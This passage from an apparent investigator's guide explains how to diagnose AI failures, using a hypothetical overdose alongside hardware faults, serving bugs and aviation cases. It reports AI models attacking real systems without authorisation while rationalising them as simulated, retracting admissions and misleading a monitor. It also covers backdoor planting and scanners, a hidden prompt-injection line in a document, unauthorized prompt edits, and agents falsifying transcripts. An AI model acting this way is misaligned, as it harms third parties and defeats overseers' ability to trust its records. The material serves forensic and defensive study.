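
The chain of thought is the closest thing investigators have to a firsthand account, but in these cases it misled them. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company had published quickly to disclose the incidents and had taken the model's repeated statements about a simulation at face value.

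Investigators can also question a copy after the failure by stopping the recorded session at a chosen point and adding a question. A fresh copy that reads the full context, including the chain of thought, has everything the failed copy had, so its answers should be as informative. But the answers depend on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when researchers presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%.

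Opus 4.7 changed its answer in the other direction. Asked whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The concession is correct, but it is poor evidence of what the model had concluded during the attack. In reruns of the key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time, so it had probably not considered the matter.

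Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the developer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let Mythos 5 continue.

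They also asked Mythos 5 about the developer after every turn of the attack. As the attack went on, it became more likely to say that the developer was simulated. New evidence might have justified this, so the researchers had another model, Opus 5, review the tool results without Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

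The stated reasons were still useful, because the researchers could test them. Several of the 16 edits removed or corrected facts that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. If those facts had been driving the attack, these edits should have reduced it, but they didn't. Suggesting what to edit is probably the best use of a chain of thought in an investigation, because the edit shows whether the stated reason mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

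Reading the actions before the reasoning can also help. In Anthropic's September study, the monitor that missed Mythos 5's break-in flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. A human investigator who starts with the model's explanation could be persuaded in the same way.

Investigators should also check that they have the model's original reasoning, because some services record only a summary written by a second model. In AISI's simulated reruns with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. The researchers think the summarising model wrote these refusals, and they also found one in the record of the original incident. Anyone relying on that record could have believed that Mythos 5 had refused and then attacked anyway.

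Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Where an edited session can mislead

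An investigator can't let a resampled agent attack the real company again, so the investigator has to simulate the results of its new actions. Both studies used another AI system to do this. The simulator may return a page that the real site would never have shown, and after a few turns the agent is working in a situation that never existed. The dosing case is easier because the model needs only the patient's record, which investigators have saved.

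The edits can also look artificial. Real computer systems seldom display a message that they are live and not a replica, so Mythos 5 may have stopped at that line partly because it looked like a message from a tester. Investigators can reduce this problem by using material that plausibly belongs in the session. Anthropic has studied a "realism win rate", which measures how easily simulated audits can be told apart from real use.

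A model that notices the simulation may behave differently, and it's hard to predict how. It might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects a test. In AISI's continuations from the full set of edits, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated only 9% of the time, so noticing the simulation probably doesn't explain its behaviour there. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that the researchers left that model out of their main analysis of the incident.

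Misbehaviour already in the record is a bigger worry. A copy that resumes halfway through an attack reads its own earlier steps and may continue the pattern. In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately starts a model from a record of reasoning and actions that begin to sabotage safety research, then observes whether the model continues. The resulting failure rate measures how well a model recovers from a bad start. To estimate how often it would make that start itself, investigators have to cut the session before the first bad step or begin a new session.

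Both studies also relied on AI models to decide whether a continuation counted as an attack, so the measured rates depend on how an attack was defined. AISI's category of continued attacks includes preparing, attempting or completing one. Anthropic reported that at action 67 of the PyPI session, Mythos 5 acted outside the test network in about 45% of one set of continuations, but in another experiment it went ahead on the next turn about 77% of the time. The experiments differed in length and in what they counted, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither is the single failure rate at action 67.

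Anthropic's researchers trust comparisons between versions of a session more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both versions. This holds only if the edit doesn't influence the grader. A line saying that the target is real might lead a grader to judge the same action more harshly, so investigators should hide the edit from the grader where they can. In the dosing case, a short program can do the grading instead of an AI, by checking whether the answer was 5 milligrams or 0.5.

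## Hardware and serving faults

If clean weights give the fatal token a probability too low for chance to explain, investigators should suspect the equipment that ran the model.

### How a chip gives a wrong answer without an error

If one of a chip's billions of transistors is too slow or too weak, the chip can get a sum wrong and pass on the result. The program keeps running and the server logs no error.

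Some chips leave the factory with defects. Factories can seldom spend more than several minutes testing each chip, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a Google study by Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025). A defect may affect only certain calculations at a certain voltage or temperature, so a short test can miss it. In 2021, Google engineers described processor cores with such defects and called them "mercurial". tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) lists some of the damage Google traced to them, including corrupted encryption keys and broken database indexes.

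Other chips pass their initial tests but go bad with use. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, and 40% appeared about a year into service. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computation had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. Mitra and colleagues put more of the blame on manufacturing defects that take time to show.

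A chip with no defects can also make a single mistake. A high-energy particle from space can flip a bit, which is one of the ways Task X might have stopped running in Bookout's Camry. The chip usually has no lasting damage, so testing it afterwards reveals nothing.

Data-centre chips commonly have error-correcting memory, which stores a few check bits with each piece of data so that it can repair a single flipped bit and usually detect two. But it protects numbers only while they are in memory. If the chip calculates a wrong number, the memory stores it with matching check bits. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the memory's error counts and silent errors, and the faulty chips' temperatures and clock speeds looked normal too. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also notes that some parts of a chip have no such protection.

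### How many chips are bad

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and these figures are lower bounds because the tests miss some bad chips. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of about one in 1,000 devices, compared with a historical rate of one in a million for random bit flips. A permanently defective chip is therefore a more likely cause than a particle flipping a bit.

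Bad chips fail intermittently. The median faulty AI accelerator at Google gave about one wrong output every 45 days of checked computing (916,000 per billion hours).

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. All 18 came from permanent faults that recurred on the same devices. Zheng and colleagues cite figures from Meta equivalent to about one incident per 3.2 million GPU-hours.

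In the dosing case, if nobody had removed the bad chips, about ten of the 10,000 would be faulty. In a month, we would expect about seven wrong results from them at Google's error rate, or about four incidents at ByteDance's rate. The two estimates are close partly by luck, since the companies counted different things and both measured training rather than serving.

If one in 100 of these errors turned a correct dose into a different but plausible one, hardware would cause such an overdose every one to two years, though that share is a guess. With 10 million sessions a month, one overdose in the first month could be a hardware fault, but investigators should probably look harder at the decimal comma first.

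### What one wrong value does to an answer

Researchers study these errors by corrupting a value on purpose while a model is running and comparing its answer with the normal one. Attackers can also tamper with a model by flipping bits.

Most single GPU faults don't make a model behave abnormally. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports 4,000 runs on each of several models. With one random fault per run, an average of 21.7% of runs behaved abnormally. With eight faults, 85.6% did, almost exactly the share expected if each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing abnormal behavior.

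Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that faults in the last three or four layers of a language model did more harm than faults in earlier layers. Each layer rescales and mixes the numbers it receives from the one before, which dilutes a single error, and late faults had fewer layers left to dilute them. Even an error that reaches the end may shift the probabilities slightly without changing which token is most likely.

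Other errors ruin the answer. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format where a few bits, called the exponent, set the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. On a set of yes-or-no questions, flips of that bit cut the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi model from 84% to 63%, while flips of any other bit left it above 80%. Faults also sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

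A fault in a stored weight lasts longer than a fault in a single calculation. The wrong weight stays in memory until the server reloads the model, so it can affect every session on that server.

An error that changes one decision and leaves the rest of the answer intact is more dangerous than an answer in the wrong language, which a nurse would probably notice. Huang and colleagues took a maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token between the 4th and the 64th. At most of these points, the final answer stayed correct nearly every time, but at two, accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers think such critical tokens are probably ones like the numbers in a calculation.

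In the dosing case, if a chip error makes the copy write "5" instead of "0" after "Give", the calculations that follow can be correct and still finish the sentence with "mg". Investigators therefore can't rule out a hardware fault just because the answer reads well.

These experiments used small models and mostly flipped one bit at a time. But when Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, fewer than 40% of bit-flip events involved a single bit. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or not valid numbers, so a server that checks only for such values would miss nearly all the corrupted results.

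A better check is to compute an important token twice. When Huang and colleagues did this for the first token of each answer, they caught 82% of the harmful faults, and users waited only 3.4% longer for that token. A dosing product could do the same for the number in the dose. It should do the second computation on a different chip, because a permanent fault might produce the same wrong number twice.

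### Running the same work on another chip

A hardware fault should follow the chip and not the input. To test for one, investigators can run the fatal session on the suspect chip and on sound chips:

1. Take the suspect chip out of service, but don't restart, repair or move it yet.
2. Copy the weights from its memory and compare them with a trusted copy. This could reveal a flipped bit that a restart would erase.
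3. Rerun the fatal session on it many times, with the same software, context and batch sizes.
4. Do the same on at least two other chips of the same type. If only one of the three differs, it is probably the faulty one.
5. Run other sessions on all three chips.

Investigators should rerun the session that failed, because a general hardware test may never trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues report that such tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues say NVIDIA's own diagnostic suite catches about 70%, but it takes hours per GPU.

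The fault may also depend on the numbers the chip processes during the session. One of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs made errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. If a chip like that failed on the patient's record and handled every other record correctly, investigators might blame the record. They can tell whether the chip or the record caused the failure only by running that record on a sound chip.

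Investigators may need many reruns to reproduce a hardware fault. In one incident at ByteDance, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved point. The first two went wrong, the next two were fine, and four of the remaining six went wrong at different steps from the earlier failures. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run came out wrong. At that rate, ten reruns would have about an 82% chance of missing the fault, and investigators would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it. The rarest fault Zheng and colleagues measured appeared in one replay in 100 million, so no practical number of clean reruns can completely rule out a fault in a chip.

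Investigators can catch more errors by comparing the chips' internal numbers as well as their text, since most errors don't change the text. But checking after every small step made ByteDance's replays take nearly eight times as long, and on two GPUs it made the errors rarer, perhaps because it changed the timing. It is better to start with a light check. Zheng and colleagues' system, which has handled 40 incidents, first compares summaries of the numbers at a few points to find the suspicious group of GPUs, then examines that group in detail.

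Sending the chip straight back to the manufacturer is often a mistake. Google returns fewer than 10% of its bad chips for analysis, choosing the ones that look most promising. Mitra and colleagues report what happened to them:

| Result of the manufacturer's analysis | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| No trouble found | 36% |
| Failed a test it had once passed | 29% |
| Defect found, and a new test written for it | 18% |
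| Known gap in the tests, but no successful new test yet | 10% |
| Damaged on the way to the manufacturer | 7% |

Some of the chips in the first row may have been sound, because engineers can't always tell which chip in a group is bad. But a defective chip can pass every test its manufacturer has, because manufacturers often can't run the customer's full workload. If a manufacturer reports "no trouble found" after the overdose, investigators should ask whether it ran the dosing model.

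A company can also look for bad chips before anyone gets hurt. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that runs the same training on different servers and compares the results. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) proposes recording every detected error under the chip's serial number, so that a company can remove a chip whose error rate rises above the fleet's normal level. After a death, that record would show whether the chip had made errors before.

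### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Serving software can fail while every chip works. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Bug | What went wrong | Requests affected | How engineers stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers configured for a much longer context | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
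| Server misconfiguration | A speed optimisation made some very unlikely tokens probable | Some to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days, and to Sonnet 4 for about a week | Reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler error | A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Some to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and perhaps to other models | Reversed the change and switched to an exact method |

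The misconfiguration produced the Thai and Chinese characters, and the compiler error could keep the sampler from choosing the most probable token.

The symptoms misled engineers. Early complaints in August looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Once the bugs overlapped, one person might report foreign characters while another reported generally poor answers, and a third, on another company's cloud service, had no trouble. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic's standard quality tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

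The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. A user routed to the wrong server could get bad answers for a whole conversation while a colleague got good ones. In a hospital, investigators could mistake that pattern for a problem with the nurse's session state. They could check whether session state was the cause by replaying the full session on a correctly configured server.

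The misconfiguration was the easiest of the three to isolate, because it produced visible nonsense and ended when engineers reversed a recent change. Anthropic then began testing for unexpected characters before each release.

The compiler error was much harder to diagnose. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and the one for Google's TPUs was mishandling the precision of some numbers. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug in the fast search for probable tokens. That bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

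Engineers reversed the change on Haiku 3.5 first, then on Opus 3 after users reported similar problems. They couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. This was sensible because tests can easily miss a bug that depends on batch size.

These bugs affected only some copies, yet replacing a chip would not have fixed any of them. Every server with the same bad setting or the same faulty compiled program could make the same mistake. Investigators therefore need to swap more than the chip. If the suspect chip reproduces the overdose, they can change one thing at a time until it stops:

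| Rerun the fatal session on | What to suspect if the overdose stops here |
|---|---|
| Another chip of the same type, with the same software and settings | The original chip |
| The same type of chip, with correct settings | The server's configuration, or the routing that sent the request there |
| The same type of chip, with an earlier version of the serving software | A recent software change |
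| A different type of chip | The compiler or other software written for the first type |

The last row is the weakest evidence because a different type of chip also rounds numbers differently, and that alone could stop the overdose if the model had scored the two doses almost equally.

### Qantas Flight 72

Aviation investigators have had to explain rare hardware events they could not reproduce. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet over Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing people who weren't wearing seat belts into the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to a faulty data unit and a flaw in the flight computers' software.

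The aircraft had three units that each measured its speed, attitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One of them began sending brief false readings, or spikes, marked as valid. The flight computers compared the readings from the three units, and if one jumped, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as a real reading. When this happened, they pushed the nose down in response to a danger that didn't exist.

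Every A330 and A340 with that software had the flaw. It had caused only one dive in more than 28 million flight hours, because only spikes with a particular timing could trigger it.

The data unit's failure was even rarer. The ATSB knew of three cases in over 128 million hours of operation, or about one per 43 million hours. Two involved the same unit, in September 2006 and on Flight 72, and the third involved a similar unit in December 2008. The unit worked normally after being switched off and on, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong.

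More than 8,000 units of this model were in service. If all had been equally likely to fail, the chance of at least two of the three failures occurring in the same unit would have been about one in 2,700. All the units ran the same software, so the investigators concluded that something in the hardware of the two affected units was probably involved. Their processor modules contained parts from the same or neighbouring manufacturing batches.

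The investigators also checked what else the three failures had in common. All three happened to the same airline, with the unit in the same position on the aircraft, and inside an area with a radius of 760 kilometres. Many people suspected a naval radio station in the area, but its signals at the aircraft were several orders of magnitude weaker than the unit was designed to tolerate. The investigators tested the wiring and reviewed the airline's maintenance without finding a cause.

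The flight recorder provided the best evidence of what went wrong inside the unit. Many of the false readings were correct values with the wrong label, as if the unit had sent out an altitude labelled as an angle. This suggested that the fault occurred when the processor module packaged its data, since the steps before and after seemed to work.

The ATSB gave each part of its explanation a different level of confidence. The failure "almost certainly" occurred in the processor module, and it "probably" needed both a rare trigger and hardware slightly susceptible to it. The investigators found that software bugs, temperature, vibration and radio interference were unlikely triggers. A particle strike was the only remaining candidate, but they concluded that the evidence was insufficient to call it the cause. They could not test the units at a suitable radiation facility, and it would be odd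 for particles to cause the same failure twice in one unit and almost never in thousands of others.

Airbus redesigned the software to handle repeated spikes, which made the same accident very unlikely whatever had caused the unit to fail. Likewise, even if investigators never learn whether a particle or a weak transistor changed "0" to "5", the hospitals can protect patients from both faults by adding a maximum-dose check.

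### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline traced the movement to one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Mechanics replaced the computer, and the aircraft passed its checks.

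Airbus found that this type of computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran a software version called L104. Without that finding, replacing the computer would have looked like a successful chip-swap test in which a good unit replaced a bad one. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure could withstand. On 28 November, European and US regulators ordered airlines to fix affected aircraft, and the European order required the fix before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, and within days fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

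The remedy for the Airbus A320 fault was a computer with software version L103+. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety specialists, one contributor was astonished that developers had got the design right and then made it worse in a later version. Similarly, an attempted fix at Anthropic exposed a bug that an older workaround had been hiding. In both cases, investigators who looked only at the failed unit would have missed the software change.

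The cause of the JetBlue incident was less certain than the recall might suggest. The US National Transportation Safety Board sent the flight computers to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination with its own investigators present. Its preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB* (reproduced in a January 2026 repost), calls the software design only a "possible contributing factor". The report did not find that radiation had struck this aircraft, and the investigation was still open.

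Regulators could order the recall without that finding, as long as they had good reason to think the other aircraft were vulnerable and the fix cost little compared with a crash. Investigators would need much stronger evidence about that one session before telling the patient's family that a particle or a faulty chip caused the death.

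## Tampering with the model, its inputs or its records

A wrong dose may also be deliberate. An intruder or an employee could have altered the weights, the system prompt, the patient's record or the software, and then changed the logs to hide it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes a hidden rule trained into the weights from a false note in an agent's memory, a malicious plugin and an instruction in an incoming document. Any of these can cause the same harmful action, so investigators have to check each place where somebody could have interfered.

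### What each kind of tampering leaves behind

| Where somebody interfered | Trace it may leave | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files that differ from the developer's release | Compare file hashes, then find which numbers differ |
| System prompt | Different wording in the recorded context | Compare with the last approved version and the change log |
| Saved memory | A note that no genuine session accounts for | Trace each note to the session and text that produced it |
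| Retrieved documents and tool results | Text that the supposed author didn't write | Compare with the original source and its edit history |
| Serving software | Unapproved program files | File hashes, signed releases and hardware attestation |
| Logs | Gaps, or entries that conflict with other records | Compare with records from separate systems |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash, so investigators can check billions of weights by comparing two hashes. This catches changes that ordinary testing would miss. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The altered model gave a planted answer when the prompt contained a trigger, but on eight ordinary prompts its most probable next token matched the original's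 at every position tested.

A matching hash proves only that the file is identical to one hashed earlier. If an intruder replaced both the weights and the published hash, the new file would pass the check. Signed releases make this harder because the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature. Investigators can use a valid signature to confirm who released the file, but not to determine whether it is safe.

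A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since compressing the weights or accidentally flipping a bit also changes the hash. Investigators should look at which weights changed. One wrong bit suggests an accident, but a few thousand altered weights in one part of the model, with no recorded release to account for them, would be hard to explain innocently.

The file on disk may also differ from what the server was running when the patient died. With hardware attestation, a security chip in the server measures the software as it loads and signs the result, so investigators can later check what the server loaded. Attestation usually doesn't cover the prompts, notes and documents that arrive afterwards, and it can't show that approved software was harmless. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can add malicious code to a model's files that runs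 as soon as a server loads them, so investigators should scan those files for malware.

If nobody kept trusted hashes, investigators can give the recorded context to a sister copy built from the developer's own release. If the two copies give different doses, investigators can swap one component at a time, as they would for a hardware fault. Tanveer's eight prompts revealed nothing because none of them contained the trigger. The fatal session should be a much better test, since the failure has already happened there once.

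### The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company as saying that someone changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

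An outside investigator could have narrowed down the causes before xAI said anything. Many users asked different questions and got replies about the same topic, so one user's message or session state couldn't explain the replies. A faulty chip would be unlikely to repeatedly produce coherent text about the same subject. The replies started suddenly, which suggested a recent change to something the copies on X shared, such as the weights, the prompt or the software.

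To tell these apart, investigators would compare the prompt with its last approved version, then replay the same questions with and without the new lines. They could also run the questions on the same weights outside X, where the changed prompt wouldn't apply.

The change log would show them the time and the account used. xAI published the time but didn't name the person or give a motive. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that earlier, in February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change.

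Integrity checks can miss tampering by insiders. An employee with permission to release a prompt may be able to release a bad one with a valid signature and a matching hash. Investigators then need to know whose account approved the change, and whether its owner or somebody else was using it.

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub and said it would set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a suspicious line, but they still need evidence that the running copies use the published text.

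One unauthorized change also doesn't necessarily explain every fault that appears around the same time. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll too, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Replaying those questions with and without the new lines could have shown whether it was.

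Two months later, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). To users, this looked much like the May incident. Nobody can tell from a prompt's wording whether its writer had permission, so the approval records matter.

### An instruction hidden in a document

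Suppose a referral letter in the patient's record contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to state doses in a way that makes them ten times too large. Every copy that reads the letter makes the mistake, and removing the line prevents it. Those results alone don't distinguish the letter from any other unusual input.

Investigators would next ask who wrote the line and for whom. A line addressed to an AI, in white text that a doctor wouldn't see, is suspicious. The case for tampering is stronger if the letter's edit history shows somebody added the line after the doctor signed the letter, or if the same line appears in unrelated patients' records. But a clinic might have written an honest note for its own software without expecting another hospital's assistant to read it.

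As with the decimal comma, the company should fix more than the trigger. Ezell and colleagues count poor screening of inputs as a separate cause that lies within the system.

Screening still misses many malicious skills (add-on packages of instructions that agents load). *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's attention, the mechanism that weighs which parts of the text matter most, to pick out a few passages, and then judges only those. The method found 68 of 82 confirmed skills with disguised malicious content (83%), while scanning the full text found 37 (45%). Those 37 included all 14 that the attention method missed. This may mean that the 82 include only skills that at least one method caught, in which case both methods' true detection rates would be lower.

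Saved memory makes the origin harder to trace. Someone may have used a document to plant a false note months before the overdose, and deleting the document wouldn't remove the note. Matsuoka also points out that the person who plants a dormant instruction may not be the one who sets it off. A clinic whose letter triggered the overdose might have known nothing about the instruction.

### A trigger planted in training

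An attacker can also plant a backdoor by adding training examples that teach the model to behave normally until it reads a certain trigger. If the developer didn't notice, it would hash and sign the poisoned weights as its official release, and every copy would pass every integrity check. In the dosing case, a backdoor triggered by decimal commas would look like an accidental flaw shared by all the copies.

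Researchers have built scanners to look for such triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs. These often contain pieces of the poisoned training data.
2. It finds fragments that recur across the outputs.
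3. It tests whether each fragment has the effects of a trigger. In a backdoored model, a trigger tends to make the output less random, change it sharply, and draw little attention from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 21%. Investigators can check the scanner's verdict by testing the trigger it proposes.

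Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. A planted dosing error would be harder to find because the wrong dose would vary by patient. The scanner also depends on memorization. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of it in a backdoored model they had trained.

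Their own method trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how suspicious they were, and its top ten scored 0.74 out of 1 for relevance to the trigger, compared with 0.01 for a random order. For another backdoored model, the score was only 0.34.

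This method also detected political censorship and a habit of cheating on coding tests. This range is useful when investigating a death, but it means a hit shows only that the model has a hidden behaviour, not that an outsider planted it.

Other scanners have trouble confirming that a model is clean. Tanveer's scanner correctly labelled four of five backdoored models and called the fifth "suspicious". But it also called all 17 clean models suspicious, so a hospital that withdrew every suspicious model would withdraw all the clean ones.

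### Why the fatal session makes the search easier

Most of these scanners have to search all possible text for an unknown trigger. Investigators with the recorded session have much less to search, because if a trigger caused the overdose, it should be somewhere in what the copy read.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a saved session could help. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never succeeded, and instead produced general-purpose strings for getting past safety training. A simple look-up, which tried about 24,000 candidates one by one, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor can't normally do that, but a saved session may already contain the trigger.

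If nobody saved the session, investigators would have to work backwards from the wrong dose to its possible causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers that had a meaning, such as a statement about the year. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Even if investigators have the session, removing one phrase at a time may not be enough to find the trigger. In some of Hughes and colleagues' models, the trigger was any mention of a particular person, however the prompt was worded.

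The model's internal activity can help investigators find the cause. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features did stop it. So if investigators find a feature that becomes active on decimal commas, they should check whether suppressing it stops the overdose before treating it as the cause.

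A trigger that depends on someone's interests may be the hardest to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to secretly favour a particular party. Five techniques that used only the models' answers never detected the loyalty, even when auditors knew what triggered it. Detection rose modestly once auditors knew whom the model favoured. Investigators could therefore start by identifying who might have gained from the error, such as a rival drug maker, and test whether the model favours that party. Auditors have sometimes done better. *AuditBench* (2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

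### Separating an attack from an accident

These technical tests can find what set off the failure, but investigators usually need evidence from outside the model to show that somebody planned it:

| | Trigger planted in training | Instruction hidden in a document |
|---|---|---|
| What it resembles | A shared flaw | An unusual input |
| Evidence of origin | The first saved version of the model with the behaviour, and the training data added just before it | The document's edit history, and the account that added the line |
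| Evidence of intent | Invented examples that pair the trigger with the harmful answer | Text written for an AI and concealed from people |
| Innocent explanation | Mistakes in genuine training data | A formatting error, or an honest note meant for other software |

Suppose the developer finds 300 training examples in which a decimal comma leads to a dose ten times too large. The flaw was probably an accident if they all came from one badly scanned textbook, and probably deliberate if one account added them in a single night and the patients in them never existed. If an attacker deleted the examples, investigators might never know whether the flaw was deliberate.

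The trigger can also suggest whether someone planted the flaw. A meaningless string that reliably produces overdoses would be very hard to explain as an accident, while a model can easily learn to misread decimal commas without tampering. A flaw that also appears with similar inputs could still be deliberate, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a planted trigger was often enough. In their smallest model, one token out of five set off the planted reply about half the time.

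### Transcripts that agents falsified

All these checks are less useful if the model could alter the records. Agents did so during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In at least 96 of them (roughly 7%), agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript didn't match what the agent had done.

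The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. As far as their reasoning showed, the agents wanted to cheat on their assigned tasks, not to deceive human investigators. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts.

The 7% figure is weak evidence about AI transcripts in general, because nearly all the agents in this sample had used the unsanctioned message board, where others were sharing the technique. It may also be too low for this incident, since better falsifications would be harder to notice. Some agents also aimed to delete or rewrite earlier entries. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded, but they couldn't rule it out.

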